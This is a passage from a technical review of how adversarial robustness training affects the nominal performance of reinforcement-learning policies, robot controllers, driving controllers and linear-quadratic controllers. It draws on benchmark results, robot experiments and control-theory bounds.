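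Weak attacks can also make it seem that robustness requires no loss of nominal return. Nakanishi and colleagues trained a penalised PPO policy on Walker2d that scored 4,323 without an attack, 428 more than standard PPO. It still scored more than 4,000 under random noise and under three stronger attacks that did not involve a learned attacker. Attackers trained with PPO lowered its score only slightly further, but attackers trained with SAC cut it to 281, below the standard policy's worst score.

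Testing a policy against more attacks does not always lower its published worst-case return. One penalised Walker2d policy seems to appear in both the 2020 and 2021 results, since its average and spread match. Its worst score was 2,076 in the 2020 tests and 2,908 in the 2021 tests, even though the 2021 tests added the learned attacker. The attacks themselves need tuning, so a worst-case return from a single publication may be off by hundreds of points.

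None of this affects the nominal returns themselves, which need no attacker to measure. It affects whether a given loss was worth accepting.

### The same ε can allow different attacks

A policy trained for a larger perturbation budget ε generally loses more nominal return, so a loss is hard to interpret without its ε. The budgets for the locomotion tasks have mostly settled at the values in the table, but the 2020 DDPG experiments used 0.2 for Ant where later work used 0.15, so the two sets of scores cannot be ranked together. The Atari budget of 1/255 has no meaningful equivalent in the locomotion tasks.

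Even equal attack budgets can allow physical errors of different sizes. Nakanishi and colleagues scaled each attack by statistics from the tested agent's own training. An agent that runs fast and swings its legs widely records a larger spread of speeds and angles, so ε = 0.15 probably allows larger errors in metres per second than it does for a slow agent. This scaling could account for part of a cautious policy's advantage under attack. Setting the budget in physical units, based on realistic sensor errors, would remove the problem.

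### Comparisons that hold up

The most reliable comparisons use policies from the same publication, with the same algorithm, type of network and budget, and a baseline that learned the task well. Few results meet all these conditions, but those that do suggest that the loss in nominal return depends heavily on the task.

HalfCheetah under SAC is the clearest case of a large loss. The baseline is strong, several robust methods lost at least 32 per cent, and the gap is far larger than the variation between episodes. The task may be partly responsible, because its reward is mostly forward speed and the runner cannot end an episode by falling. A standard policy can therefore score well with a very fast gait that relies on accurate readings. Random noise within the budget reduced the standard policy's return from 10,985 to 6,411.

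For PPO on the same task, the size of the loss is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured a 49 per cent loss with the penalty in 2021. Nakanishi and colleagues later measured a 5 per cent loss after retuning the penalty and adding a memory, but their baseline was about 1,200 points lower. Measured against the 2021 baseline, their policy would have lost 21 per cent.

The SAC results on Walker2d are the best evidence that the loss can be negligible. The penalty lowered the nominal score by 26 points, from 5,866, and raised the worst score from 337 to 5,180. Both policies used the same algorithm and the same amount of training, and the baseline had the second-highest nominal score on the task.

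In these comparisons, robust training does not consistently lower nominal return on Hopper. It also had little room to improve robustness under SAC, because the standard policy still scored 2,979 under the strongest attack. Nakanishi and colleagues cite earlier theory that SAC's training, which rewards some randomness in the policy's actions, provides some robustness by itself. With PPO, the standard policy's lowest score under attack on the same task was 636, so vulnerability depends partly on the algorithm.

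The 2020 Atari results suggest that robust policies lose roughly 0 to 12 per cent of nominal return when the attacker can change the image only very slightly. The results come from a handful of games and give little indication of how the loss would grow with larger changes.

### What the lost return buys

One way to judge a loss is to ask how often an attack would have to happen before the robust policy earned more on average. Suppose the strongest known attack hits a fraction p of episodes and the rest are clean. The two policies then earn the same when

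p = nominal loss / (nominal loss + gain in attacked return).

On HalfCheetah, the virtual-attacker policy loses 4,958 in nominal return and gains 4,698 under attack, so it has a higher average return than the non-robust policy only if more than 51 per cent of episodes are under attack. This break-even share, p, is about 0.5 per cent for the penalised SAC policy on Walker2d. It is 12 per cent for Freeway and 6 per cent for Bank Heist.

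In these figures, a failure under attack counts only as a low score. A real machine that falls over or hits someone does more harm than a benchmark reward reflects, so its owner might accept a large nominal loss to prevent failures under rare attacks. But the calculation shows how much two "robust" policies can differ in the nominal return they lose for the robustness they gain.

Robust training can also protect against random noise. On Ant, noise within the budget reduced standard SAC's score from 6,583 to 996, while the virtual-attacker policy's score fell only from 6,719 to 6,552. On HalfCheetah, the noise also barely affected the robust policy, but the standard policy still scored 511 points more, and the robust policy did better only under deliberate attack.

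The protection from adversarial training may not extend to changes outside the budget. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents on images with natural changes such as different brightness, blur or rotation. Ordinarily trained agents coped better than adversarially trained ones, whose training had not included such changes. A budget of 1/255 lets each pixel change by one step of brightness, whereas making the screen 10 per cent brighter changes a bright pixel by about 25 steps.

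Korkmaz's finding is limited to images and the training methods of its time, so it does not show that a robust walking policy would cope badly with a worn joint, for example. It does weaken a common justification for accepting lower nominal return, which is that the policy becomes more dependable in general. An engineer who accepts a lower score to protect against a dirty lens or a low sun needs to test the policy under those conditions, because a good score against small adversarial perturbations does not predict how it will perform there.

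## What happens to robots and driving controllers trained this way?

Lechner and colleagues trained a four-wheeled carrier robot in 2021 and found in physical tests that robust training made it fail tasks the standard version completed. In simulated driving, the effects range from cars that leave the road to a car that drives about 4 per cent more slowly.

### A robot that follows a person

The robot has a camera and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object in 541 directions. A person switches the robot on with one gesture and off with another. While it is on, it turns to face the person and keeps about a metre away. One neural network reads gestures from the camera images. A second, the follow network, turns each lidar scan into one of seven commands: stay, or move straight, left or right, either forwards or backwards. Both networks learned from labelled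 examples rather than by reinforcement learning, with 1,825 images for the gestures and 2,705 scans for the following.

The follow network drives the motors directly, so one wrong "forward" command could push the robot into the person. Lechner and colleagues therefore trained three versions that would provably never choose a forward command when the scan showed an obstacle close in front. Their method, safety-domain training, starts with a set of scans and a list of acceptable commands for that set. It computes an upper limit on the network's worst error over the set and reduces that limit together with the ordinary error. Adversarial training is the special case where each set contains only the inputs within ε of one training example.

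The three versions differ in what counts as an obstacle. At level 1, three neighbouring rays must measure less than 20 centimetres. At level 2, one is enough. Level 3 also needs only one, but it covers scans in which the other rays measure up to 4 metres, compared with 3 metres at the lower levels.

| Follow network | Accuracy on new scans | Scenarios completed | Scenarios failed |
|---|---|---|---|
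| Standard | 84.7% | 7 of 7 | None |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 | Around boxes, narrow hallway |
| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 | Around boxes, narrow hallway, through a gate |
| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 | All, including the plain one with no obstacles |

The guarantee probably did not force these failures. It applies only when something is within 20 centimetres of the robot's front, and a controller that kept a little further from the boxes could satisfy it and still get past them. There may have been less room to do this in the hallway.

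The level 3 network reached only 57.3 per cent accuracy on its own training scans, compared with 97.1 per cent at level 2. The robot therefore fails the plain scenario because its network never learned the task, not because it is conservative. The calculation behind the guarantee may be the cause, because the computed limit on the error tends to become looser as the set of scans grows.

Lechner and colleagues found that an attacker could alter a scan so that the standard network chose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres ahead, which could make the robot hit it. The three guaranteed networks were immune to this attack, but even the best of them failed two scenarios, while the standard robot completed them all.

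Lechner and colleagues trained the gesture network with ordinary adversarial training, using budgets (ε) of 1 and 2 brightness steps per pixel. A two-step change, which a person cannot see, was enough to turn a stop gesture into a start gesture. Over seven scenarios, the standard network and the network trained at ε = 1 each misread 2 gestures, while the network trained at ε = 2 misread 18. These totals include only mistakes that switched the robot on or off, so a false "on" did not count if the robot was already on.

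The network trained at ε = 2 also gained little protection from attacks. It classified only 32.5 per cent of attacked training images correctly, about the rate expected from guessing at random among three gestures. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 98.4 to 71.9 per cent. Lechner and colleagues had retrained only the last few layers of a network that already recognised everyday objects, which may have kept it from becoming robust.

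### Where the mistakes occur

Lechner and colleagues sort a controller's errors by where they occur among its possible inputs. L is the size of the error on one input, and η is the largest error the designer will accept.

- A transient error is a single input with L above η, while L is below η for every other input within a distance ε. One misread camera frame among correctly read ones is an example.
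- A systematic error means that L is above η for every input, as when a robot always steers too far left.
- A conditional error means that the average L is above η within some region of inputs and below η outside it. A robot that drives well except in narrow passages has this defect.

Training stops only when the worst error inside every protected set is at most δ, so the average error inside those sets is also at most δ. The theorem shows that if the task is hard enough for the overall training error to be at least δ, and performance on new data is no better than in training, then the average error outside the protected sets is at least as large as the average error inside them.

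This result compares two regions for the same network, so it does not prove that safety training created the errors outside the protected sets. Lechner and colleagues reach that conclusion by also assuming that a network's performance on an example does not depend on examples far away from it, and that retraining does not introduce errors by itself. Under these assumptions, any new errors should lie just outside the protected sets.

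The robot's behaviour fits this account fairly well, although one robot and seven scenarios are a small test of a general theory. At levels 1 and 2, the follow network failed only while moving forwards, close to the situations where the guarantee forbids forward movement. Every scenario that failed at level 1 also failed at the stricter levels. Adversarial training instead protects many small regions spread over all the data, so Lechner and colleagues expected scattered transient errors. The misread gestures did occur in all seven scenarios.

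The harm an error does also depends on the rest of the controller. A wrong motor command lasts until the next scan. A single misread gesture can switch the robot on and leave it on until someone switches it off, so even rare, transient errors matter for the gesture network.

### Larger networks and newer training methods

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) checked whether improvements in adversarial training since these tests were enough. The researchers trained 456 networks on three tasks: steering a car, reading the robot's gestures and following a person by lidar. They varied the size of the networks and tried vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They also tried smoother activation functions, a stronger penalty on large weights, and adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs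 the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

For the driving task, a camera recorded the road while a person drove a car around a test track. Each network learned to predict the curvature of the road ahead from these images, then steered a car in a simulator. For each type of network and each training budget from 0 to 8, Lechner and colleagues ran 400 drives, 100 each in summer, winter, autumn and night conditions. The training images included only summer and winter. A drive counted as a crash if the car left the road.

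Most of the standard networks completed all 200 summer and winter drives without a crash. At the larger training budgets, no network could drive safely. A convolutional network with 7.7 million parameters and a vision transformer with 2.0 million performed better than the 440,000-parameter baseline. Smoother activation functions made the driving worse, and the stronger weight penalty helped only at small budgets.

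Adversarial training worsened driving further in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn, and the standard networks drove best across the four conditions combined. This agrees with Korkmaz's finding that adversarially trained Atari agents coped worse with natural changes to the image. The drives involved no attacker, so they measured the loss from robust training but not the protection it might have given.

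The networks that crashed predicted only the road's curvature, so they could not slow down or stop when the image was unclear. The crashes are therefore not a sign of caution. A network that could also brake might have slowed down instead of leaving the road.

The gesture results are more mixed. Lechner and colleagues trained each network five times, this time retraining all its layers, and collected 459 new images to represent real use of the robot. In the table, the attacked images come from the original collection and the clean ones from the new set, so a network can score higher under attack than without one. "AWP" stands for adversarial weight perturbation.

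| Network and parameters | Training | Accuracy on new clean images | Accuracy under attack, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, 24 million | Standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50, 24 million | ε = 1 | 86.1% | 18.9% |
| ResNet50, 24 million | ε = 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ResNet101, 43 million | ε = 8 | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| ViT-Small, 22 million | Standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Small, 22 million | ε = 8 with AWP | 66.6% | 61.4% |
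| ViT-Large, 304 million | Standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large, 304 million | ε = 8 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| ViT-Large, 304 million | ε = 8 with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The ResNet101 row shows how a score under attack can overstate how useful a network is. About 41 per cent of the new images and 45 per cent of the original ones show a person making neither gesture. A network that called every image "idle" would score almost exactly what ResNet101 did, and no attack could lower its score, but the robot would never switch on. Several other networks trained at ε = 8 have nearly the same pair of scores and probably learned the same useless rule.

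ViT-Large with AWP is the exception to the general pattern. It scored 88.9 per cent on clean images, 3 points more than the same network with standard training, and was the most robust network in the comparison. It still scored 5.2 points less than ViT-Small, the best network with standard training. An engineer choosing a controller would use the second comparison, because with standard training they could deploy ViT-Small instead of the lower-scoring ViT-Large.

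The 3-point gain could be due to chance, because the scores varied by 2.5 and 3.1 points across five training runs each. Standard training may also work poorly for such a large network with fewer than 2,000 training images. Adversarial training at ε = 1, without AWP, raised the same network's clean score to 89.9 per cent, so small perturbations may have kept it from memorising the images.

Lechner and colleagues estimate from the 2021 robot tests that the gesture network needs more than 90 per cent accuracy on validation images to work acceptably. The exception comes close at 88.9 per cent, but that was measured on the new images, which may be harder. The threshold is also rough, because it is based on only three gesture networks. Running the new network through the same seven scenarios would show whether it works acceptably.

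### How much network size helps

Lechner and colleagues tested large networks partly because of a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke. A network needs roughly n parameters to fit n training examples, but at least about n × d to fit them smoothly, where d is the number of values in each input.

Taken literally, the rule requires about 360 million parameters for the gesture images. The exception, ViT-Large, is the only network near that size, with 304 million parameters; the others have between 22 and 86 million. But size alone was not enough, because ViT-Large scored only 47.2 per cent on clean images at ε = 8 without AWP.

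The lidar task is a useful check because its inputs are small. With 2,705 scans of 541 readings, the rule requires about 1.5 million parameters. Lechner and colleagues trained follow networks with 360,000, 1.4 million, 3.2 million and 5.7 million parameters. At level 1, the three largest scored 78.6, 77.4 and 78.7 per cent on validation scans, so exceeding the required size made no visible difference. At level 2, the smallest network scored 76.3 per cent and the largest 78.5. At level 3, every size scored between 51 and 54 per cent.

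No guaranteed follow network reached 80 per cent, the minimum Lechner and colleagues consider acceptable for the robot's behaviour. The standard networks scored between 83 and 85 per cent. The theorem gives a size below which a smooth fit is impossible, but training may not find one above that size. The lidar networks also had to satisfy a formal guarantee over large sets of scans, which is harder than resisting small perturbations.

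Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the improvements from the newer methods by an order of magnitude. This fits the driving and lidar results, but not ViT-Large with AWP, which scored 69 points higher under attack than its standard version with no loss on clean images. They also observe that the methods worked best in combination and suggest that further combinations might close the gap.

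### What carries over to reinforcement learning

The networks in the Lechner experiments learned from labelled examples, and their training ignored the later effects of actions. Two of the four causes of conservatism described earlier, pessimism that spreads backwards and preparation for repeated attacks, therefore do not apply to these networks. Training them to give the same answer for every input within ε can still make them too insensitive to differences between inputs.

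The practical lesson about testing also applies to reinforcement learners. When a controller acts many times a second, a modest fall in average accuracy can cause it to fail a task, as it did when an 8-point drop led to two failed scenarios. The percentages do not transfer, because the driving networks learned only from a human driver's recordings, while a reinforcement learner practises in situations that its own mistakes create and may learn to recover from them.

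Robots often combine the two kinds of learning. If a reinforcement-learning policy acts on the output of a separately trained camera network, adversarially training that network could reduce the robot's performance even if the policy has not changed.

### Keeping away from a pedestrian

A simulated robot that avoids a pedestrian gives more direct evidence of caution. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) trained a standard DQN agent on clean observations and added the defence afterwards. The robot chooses actions by the max-min rule that Sun and Zheng later used, but it compares guaranteed lower bounds on the actions' worst-case values instead of the exact values. The designer sets how much error in the pedestrian's position the robot allows for.

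The defence applies the same worst-case reasoning as adversarial training, but without changing the trained network. With an assumed error of zero, the robot behaves exactly like the standard agent, so differences in its behaviour come from the caution in the decision rule rather than from variation between training runs.

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) plots the paths of a robot near a pedestrian. The robot always moves at 1 metre per second and can only choose its heading, so it cannot slow down to be cautious. Instead, it gives the pedestrian more room as the assumed error in its observations increases, even though those observations are accurate. When it allows for an error of 2 metres, it runs away and never reaches its goal.

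If the robot and the pedestrian each have a radius of half a metre, as in one of the 2019 examples, they touch when their centres are 1 metre apart. So a robot that allows for a 2-metre error must treat a pedestrian who appears to be 3 metres away as possibly touching it already. Lütjens and colleagues compare this with the freezing robot problem, in which a robot in a crowd stops because every available action might lead to a collision.

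A second cause is that the network's value estimates are unreliable for positions that rarely occurred in training. A large assumed error includes such positions, so the robot avoids an action because of a poor estimate for an unlikely situation. Everett and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the retreat, since the robot's evasive moves take it into unfamiliar states where the estimates are even worse.

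Everett and colleagues repeated the test with a slower calculation that gives tighter mathematical limits. For assumed errors below 0.1, the robot chose the same action more than 99 per cent of the time, which suggests that loose limits contribute little to its caution in that range. They also tested Pong, where an attacker shifted the image of the ball by a few pixels and the defence could check every possible position exactly. The score fell once the agent allowed for a larger shift than the attacker used, so excessive caution can reduce performance even when the worst case is calculated exactly.

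In the pedestrian task, the robot earns 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 0.25 for a collision, and gets nothing if it fails to arrive. A robot that reaches the goal one time in five and collides the other four times averages zero, the same as one that runs away. Timid robots therefore miss out on a lot of reward under this scoring. In 2020, the reward dropped sharply once the assumed error exceeded about 0.2, whereas in 2019 the drop began at about 0.1.

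Lütjens and colleagues found that smaller settings of the defence reduced the unattacked reward only marginally. But the reward has no term for travel time, so a robot that takes a long detour and still arrives scores the same as one that goes straight there. Journeys could therefore have become noticeably longer despite the small loss of reward. Measuring path length or arrival time would show whether they did.

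The extra distance also helped against a threat it was not meant for. When Everett and colleagues gave the robot accurate observations but placed it among agents that deliberately tried to hit it, moderate settings reduced the number of collisions. The setting had little effect when the other agent cooperated and did half of the avoiding.

### Speed in traffic

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* directly measures the speed of a simulated car that turns left across oncoming traffic. The task is a suitable test of conservatism because a cautious driver would wait for a larger gap, which lowers the average speed. The car can accelerate or brake, and its top speed is 15 metres per second. An attempt succeeds if the car reaches the target lane without a collision.

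The table gives average results with and without the strongest attack tested, at ε = 0.05. The study introduces IGCARL. DARRL is an earlier adversarial training method, and FNI trains for safety but without attacked observations.

| Controller | Speed, no attack (m/s) | Success, no attack | Success, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAC | 13.11 | 100% | 6.5% |
| FNI | 12.76 | 100% | 7.0% |
| DARRL | 12.78 | 98.5% | 68.2% |
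| IGCARL | 12.57 | 100% | 87.2% |

IGCARL was 4.1 per cent slower than standard SAC when nobody attacked, which adds about a third of a second over 100 metres. The study's text reports a gap of 2.5 per cent from the fastest controller, but the published averages give 4.2 per cent. Either way, the loss is small compared with the gain under attack, and the car evidently did not wait at the junction until the road was empty.

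Part of the slowdown may come from training for safety rather than for resistance to attacks. FNI was trained without an attacker and was still 2.7 per cent slower than SAC. But another safety-trained controller was as fast as SAC, so a safety constraint does not always reduce speed. IGCARL both trains against an attacker and limits the estimated collision risk on clean observations, so comparing complete methods cannot separate the two effects.

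DARRL's small drop in success rate may come from a single bad training run. Its average of 98.5 per cent and spread of 3.35 points are exactly what five runs would give if four never crashed and the fifth crashed in 7.5 per cent of its drives. In that case, the fifth controller would have a serious defect, although the average makes all five look slightly weak.

Whether the robust car is the better choice depends on the strength of the attack. At ε = 0.01, standard SAC succeeded in 99.2 per cent of drives and IGCARL in 96.0 per cent, so the standard car was at least as safe, and it was also faster. At ε = 0.03, SAC's success rate fell to 35 per cent, while IGCARL's was 74.5 per cent. An engineer who expects only very small sensor errors would gain nothing from IGCARL in this task.

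Speed alone can also be misleading, because high speed is evidence of low conservatism only if the car reaches its destination. Under the ε = 0.03 attack, SAC's average speed rose to 13.58 metres per second because the attacker was steering it into collisions at full speed.

A second measure of caution is the distance a car travels before completing a lane change. In simulations for *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a planner that assumed its predictions of other drivers were correct finished a change after 60 to 70 metres. A planner that allowed for the full range of prediction errors needed 90 to 100 metres. Over many runs, this robust planner completed the lane change in 75 per cent and collided in 1 per cent. In the remaining runs, roughly a quarter, it stayed in its lane. Neither planner used reinforcement learning, and the errors were in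 predictions of other drivers' behaviour rather than in sensor readings. The results therefore illustrate excessive caution on a motorway but do not measure how much of it adversarial training causes.

He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, address tampered observations with a reinforcement-learning policy designed for the worst perception error. *Towards safe autonomous driving* describes a related method that trains an attacker alongside the driving policy and limits how far the attacker can change the policy's actions. It reports that the method preserves driving performance on lane changes in complex motorway traffic. Overall performance could be preserved even if the car waits longer for a gap, so distance and completion rate are worth measuring separately.

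### Inferring speed for legged robots

The benchmark studies report returns for their simulated legged robots but not speeds, so any slowness has to be inferred. This can be done fairly precisely for HalfCheetah, whose standard reward at each of 1,000 steps is the robot's forward speed in metres per second minus an effort penalty of at most 0.6. Nakanishi and colleagues' standard SAC policy had a return of 10,985, so it must have averaged between 11.0 and 11.6 metres per second. Their robust policy had a return of 6,027, which implies an average between 6.0 and 6.6. Robust training therefore cut the robot's speed by at least about 40 per cent.

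On Walker2d, the standard and penalised SAC policies scored 5,866 and 5,840. If both stayed upright for the full episode, they walked at about 4.8 or 4.9 metres per second, so the penalty made almost no difference to speed. Ant's return is harder to interpret because it includes a bonus for staying upright and a much larger penalty for effort. A robust Ant could score the same as a standard one while walking more slowly and using less force.

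These speeds come from simulated robots, and a real robot might not be able to use the fastest gaits. If motor limits or a slippery floor already force the standard policy to walk slowly, there is less speed to lose through robust training. A hardware test would need to compare the robust policy with the fastest standard policy that the robot can run safely.

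## When must robustness cost nominal performance?

Theory gives three reasons why a robust policy may have to give up nominal return. An attacker may be able to disguise states that need different actions, preparing for disturbances may take extra control effort, or the best safe policy may already operate at a safety limit. Each reason applies only to some tasks, and the unavoidable loss is sometimes well below one per cent.

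### No policy is best from every state

Zhang and colleagues used their 2020 three-state example, in which the attacker can report any state as any other, to prove that an optimal robust policy need not exist. The states form a circle, and at each step the agent either stays or moves to the next state. Moving earns 1 point in state 1, staying earns 1 point in states 2 and 3, and the other choices earn nothing. (The published list of transitions contains misprints, but the returns fit this description.) Without an attack, the best policy moves from state 1 and stays in states 2 and 3, for a return of 100.

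The table gives the expected worst-case return of five policies from each starting state. The first four are examples from Zhang and colleagues, and the fifth is a different mixture evaluated with the same calculation.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
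| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

An optimal robust policy would need the highest possible worst-case return from all three states. No policy can achieve this for both state 1 and state 2. To guarantee 100 from state 2, a policy has to stay at every step, and because the attacker can show it any reading there, it has to stay after every reading. But then it also stays in state 1 forever and earns nothing there, while other policies guarantee about 60 from that state.

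The example also shows why a robust policy may have to randomise. A deterministic policy that responds differently to different readings earns 0, because the attacker can always trigger the wrong action. The only other deterministic policies are "always stay" and "always move on", and the better of these earns 33.7 from state 1. Choosing between the two actions by tossing a coin earns 50, and staying with probability 0.9 earns 60.7. An ordinary Markov decision process, by contrast, always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any random one.

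No policy without memory can guarantee a return of more than about 60.7 from state 1. The attacker can always report the same state, so the policy has the same action probabilities everywhere. When starting from state 1, the best such policy stays with probability about 0.9.

The theorem does not involve nominal return. If the designer knows where episodes start, a policy with the best guaranteed return does exist in this example. For episodes that start in state 1, that policy returns 60.7 with or without an attack, so its nominal loss is 39.3. If all three starting states are equally likely, the best policy is always to stay, which gives an average return of 66.7 and a nominal loss of 33.3.

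Both losses depend on which states the attacker can make look alike. If the attacker could only swap states 2 and 3, the ordinary policy would still earn 100, because staying is right in both. The losses appear only when the attacker can make state 1 look like one of the others.

The losses also depend on the policy having no memory. An agent that knows it started in state 1 can move on once and then stay there, ignoring its readings, and earn 100 under any attack. If it does not know where it started but can tell when it has earned a point, it can stay once to find out. If it earns nothing, it must have been in state 1, so it moves on and then stays, losing 1 point out of 100. Zhang and colleagues' proof covers only policies that respond to the current reading alone, so it does not rule out these solutions. Memory would not help the car at the single obstacle, because the car has no earlier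 evidence about which side is clear.

### Linear control

In linear control, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the controller's command and any disturbances. Engineers often use this model for machines that stay close to a target, such as an aircraft in steady flight. Its simplicity lets them calculate the nominal loss. The field measures performance as a cost to minimise, so this loss is the robust controller's extra cost when nobody attacks.

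Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, studied the system

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ + δₜ.

Here x is the deviation from the target and u is the command. The matrix A describes how a deviation develops by itself, and B the effect of a command. The disturbance has two parts, random noise w and a push δ from an attacker who knows the state, the command and the noise so far. The cost at each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q and R set the penalties for deviation and command. The standard controller, the linear-quadratic regulator, minimises the long-run average cost when δ is zero. The adversarially robust controller minimises the average cost under the noise and the worst pushes whose average power stays within a budget.

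To solve this problem, Lee and colleagues first replaced the attacker's budget with a penalty. The attacker can choose a disturbance of any size, but its objective is reduced by γ² times the squared size of the disturbance. In this literature, γ is not a discount factor. A high γ means a weak attacker, and as γ grows, the robust controller approaches the standard one.

They proved that the nominal cost gap between the two controllers is at most of order σ²γ⁻⁴ν⁻¹ and at least of order σ²γ⁻⁴η². The symbols have the following meanings:

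- σ² is the variance of the random noise. More noise means more deviations to correct, and the robust controller overpays a little for each correction.
- γ is the square root of the attacker's price. For a weak attacker, doubling γ² divides the gap by about four.
- ν measures how well the commands can move the system in the direction they affect least. Formally, it is the smallest singular value of the controllability gramian, a matrix that adds up the effect of commands over several steps. If the controller can barely influence some direction, ν is small and the upper limit on the gap is large.
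- η measures how far disturbances can move the system while the standard controller is running, in the direction where they have the most effect. If η is large, the gap must be large too.

When γ is large, the robust controller's settings differ from the standard ones by an amount proportional to 1/γ². The standard settings minimize the nominal cost, so a small change from them raises that cost in proportion to the square of the change, or 1/γ⁴.

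The full bounds contain many other factors and hold only if γ is large enough. They apply to the penalized attacker rather than the one with a fixed budget. Lee and colleagues expect the gap to depend on the same properties in both cases, and their simulations support this.

### A worked example with one state

Suppose that the system has one state and that A, B, Q, R and σ all equal 1. A deviation then persists until the controller corrects it, and the cost at each step is x² + u². The controller uses the command u = −kx, so k is the fraction of the deviation that it corrects at each step. Lee and colleagues' equations reduce to

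k² + k = γ² / (γ² − 1), with nominal cost (1 + k²) / (2k − k²).

The last column of the table shows the extra cost when an attacker adds a push of 1 at every step. Without noise, a constant push does more damage than any other attack with the same average power.

| Attacker's price γ² | Fraction corrected, k | Nominal cost | Nominal loss | Extra cost of a constant push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.618 | 1.618 | 0 | 3.62 |
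| 20 | 0.641 | 1.620 | 0.1% | 3.43 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 1.625 | 0.4% | 3.25 |
| 5 | 0.725 | 1.650 | 2.0% | 2.90 |
| 3 | 0.823 | 1.731 | 7.0% | 2.48 |
| Just above 2 | close to 1 | close to 2 | 24% | 2.00 |

A small gain in robustness therefore sacrifices little nominal performance here. Raising k from 0.618 to 0.667 increases the nominal cost by 0.4 per cent and reduces the damage from a constant push by 10 per cent. The change lowers the total cost if the push is larger than about 0.14, or 14 per cent of the noise's standard deviation. Raising k close to 1 lowers the total cost only if the push exceeds about 0.49. A controller with k above 1 would reduce the damage from a constant push further, but a push that alternates in direction would do more harm. Against the worst attack of the same average power, no controller can hold the damage below 2, however much nominal performance it gives up.

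A controller can lose nominal performance without responding more slowly or cautiously. The robust controller in this example corrects deviations more forcefully than the standard one, and most of its nominal loss comes from extra effort that does little to reduce them. As k rises from 0.618 to 1, the average squared effort rises from 0.45 to 1, while the average squared deviation falls only from 1.17 to 1.

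Weaker controls make the loss larger. If B is 0.5 instead of 1, so that each command has half the effect, the loss at γ² = 10 rises from 0.4 to 6.6 per cent. Although ν falls only to a quarter of its earlier value, the absolute loss grows about 24-fold because other terms in the bound also depend on B.

The loss disappears when R, the penalty on control effort, is zero, because the standard and robust controllers then both correct the whole deviation at every step. So even in linear control the loss is not universal, although the exceptions are special cases. The loss arises because the robust controller uses effort to prepare for pushes that do not come. The attacker hides nothing in this setting, since the controller always sees the true state.

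Lee and colleagues also tested a simplified model of a Boeing 747 in level flight. With random noise alone, the standard controller performed best and the robust one came close. When the noise's average drifted slowly, the robust controller did better than the standard controller and two older robust designs. It was also the best under the worst-case attack it was designed for. Drifting disturbances, such as changing wind, are common in practice, so a small nominal loss may be worth accepting even without an attacker.

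### When the attacker falsifies the measurement

Pushing a machine is different from tampering with its sensors. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to observation attacks by studying a system that must infer its state from noisy measurements. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which predicts the next state and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The paper measures performance by the average squared error of the estimate.

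Bounds on the loss have been derived for two cases. In the first, the attacker perturbs the state but not the measurements, so this is not an observation attack, even though the task is estimation. In the second, the attacker can also falsify the measurement, but this case covers only systems with one state and one measurement.

For estimation, the size of the loss depends on observability, which is how much the measurements reveal about the state. In the one-state system, the measurement is c times the state, plus noise and any falsification. The loss grows as c approaches zero. A falsification of 0.1 can hide a difference of 0.1 in the state when c is 1, but a difference of 1 when c is 0.1. The loss is also larger when the filter's errors die away slowly.

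Lee and colleagues compared the bounds with the actual loss for a system with A = 0.9 and γ = 4. The lower bound was close to the actual loss at every value of c they tried, but the upper bound was too high by several orders of magnitude. The upper bound can therefore help identify which systems will have a large loss, but not how large that loss will be.

Most controllers must act on an estimate of the state. In simulations of a simple two-state system, weak controls and uninformative measurements together made the trade-off between robustness and nominal performance more severe than either did alone. Lee and colleagues also simulated balancing a pole by watching one point on it. Lowering the point made its position less informative about the pole's tilt, and the robust controller lost more nominal performance.

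These attacks still differ from the observation perturbations in reinforcement-learning benchmarks. The attacker's budget limits its average power over time, so it can falsify little for a while and then make one large falsification, whereas ε limits the perturbation of each reading separately. The attacker can also disturb the state while it falsifies the measurement. The formulas do not carry over to neural-network policies, but the dependence on observability probably does, because an attacker with any kind of budget can hide larger differences from a less informative sensor.

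### Doyle's example

Control engineers knew long before deep learning that the controller with the best nominal performance can be fragile. A linear-quadratic regulator tolerates large errors in actuator strength when it has access to the true state. In 1978 John Doyle showed that this tolerance can almost vanish when a Kalman filter estimates the state instead, even if the combination is optimal for the expected noise.

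*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) gives a numerical version of Doyle's example. Without control, the system's deviations eventually grow by about 10.5 per cent per step. The optimal controller has an average cost of 137,300. It keeps the system stable only if the actuators have between 98.02 and 100.07 per cent of their expected strength.

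A sensor error can have the same effect. The controller's commands are proportional to its measurements, so a sensor that reads 0.1 per cent too high makes every command 0.1 per cent too strong, which is enough to destabilise the system. Unlike the benchmark perturbations, this error grows with the measurement. An error with a fixed maximum size could not destabilise a stable linear system, although it could still cause large deviations.

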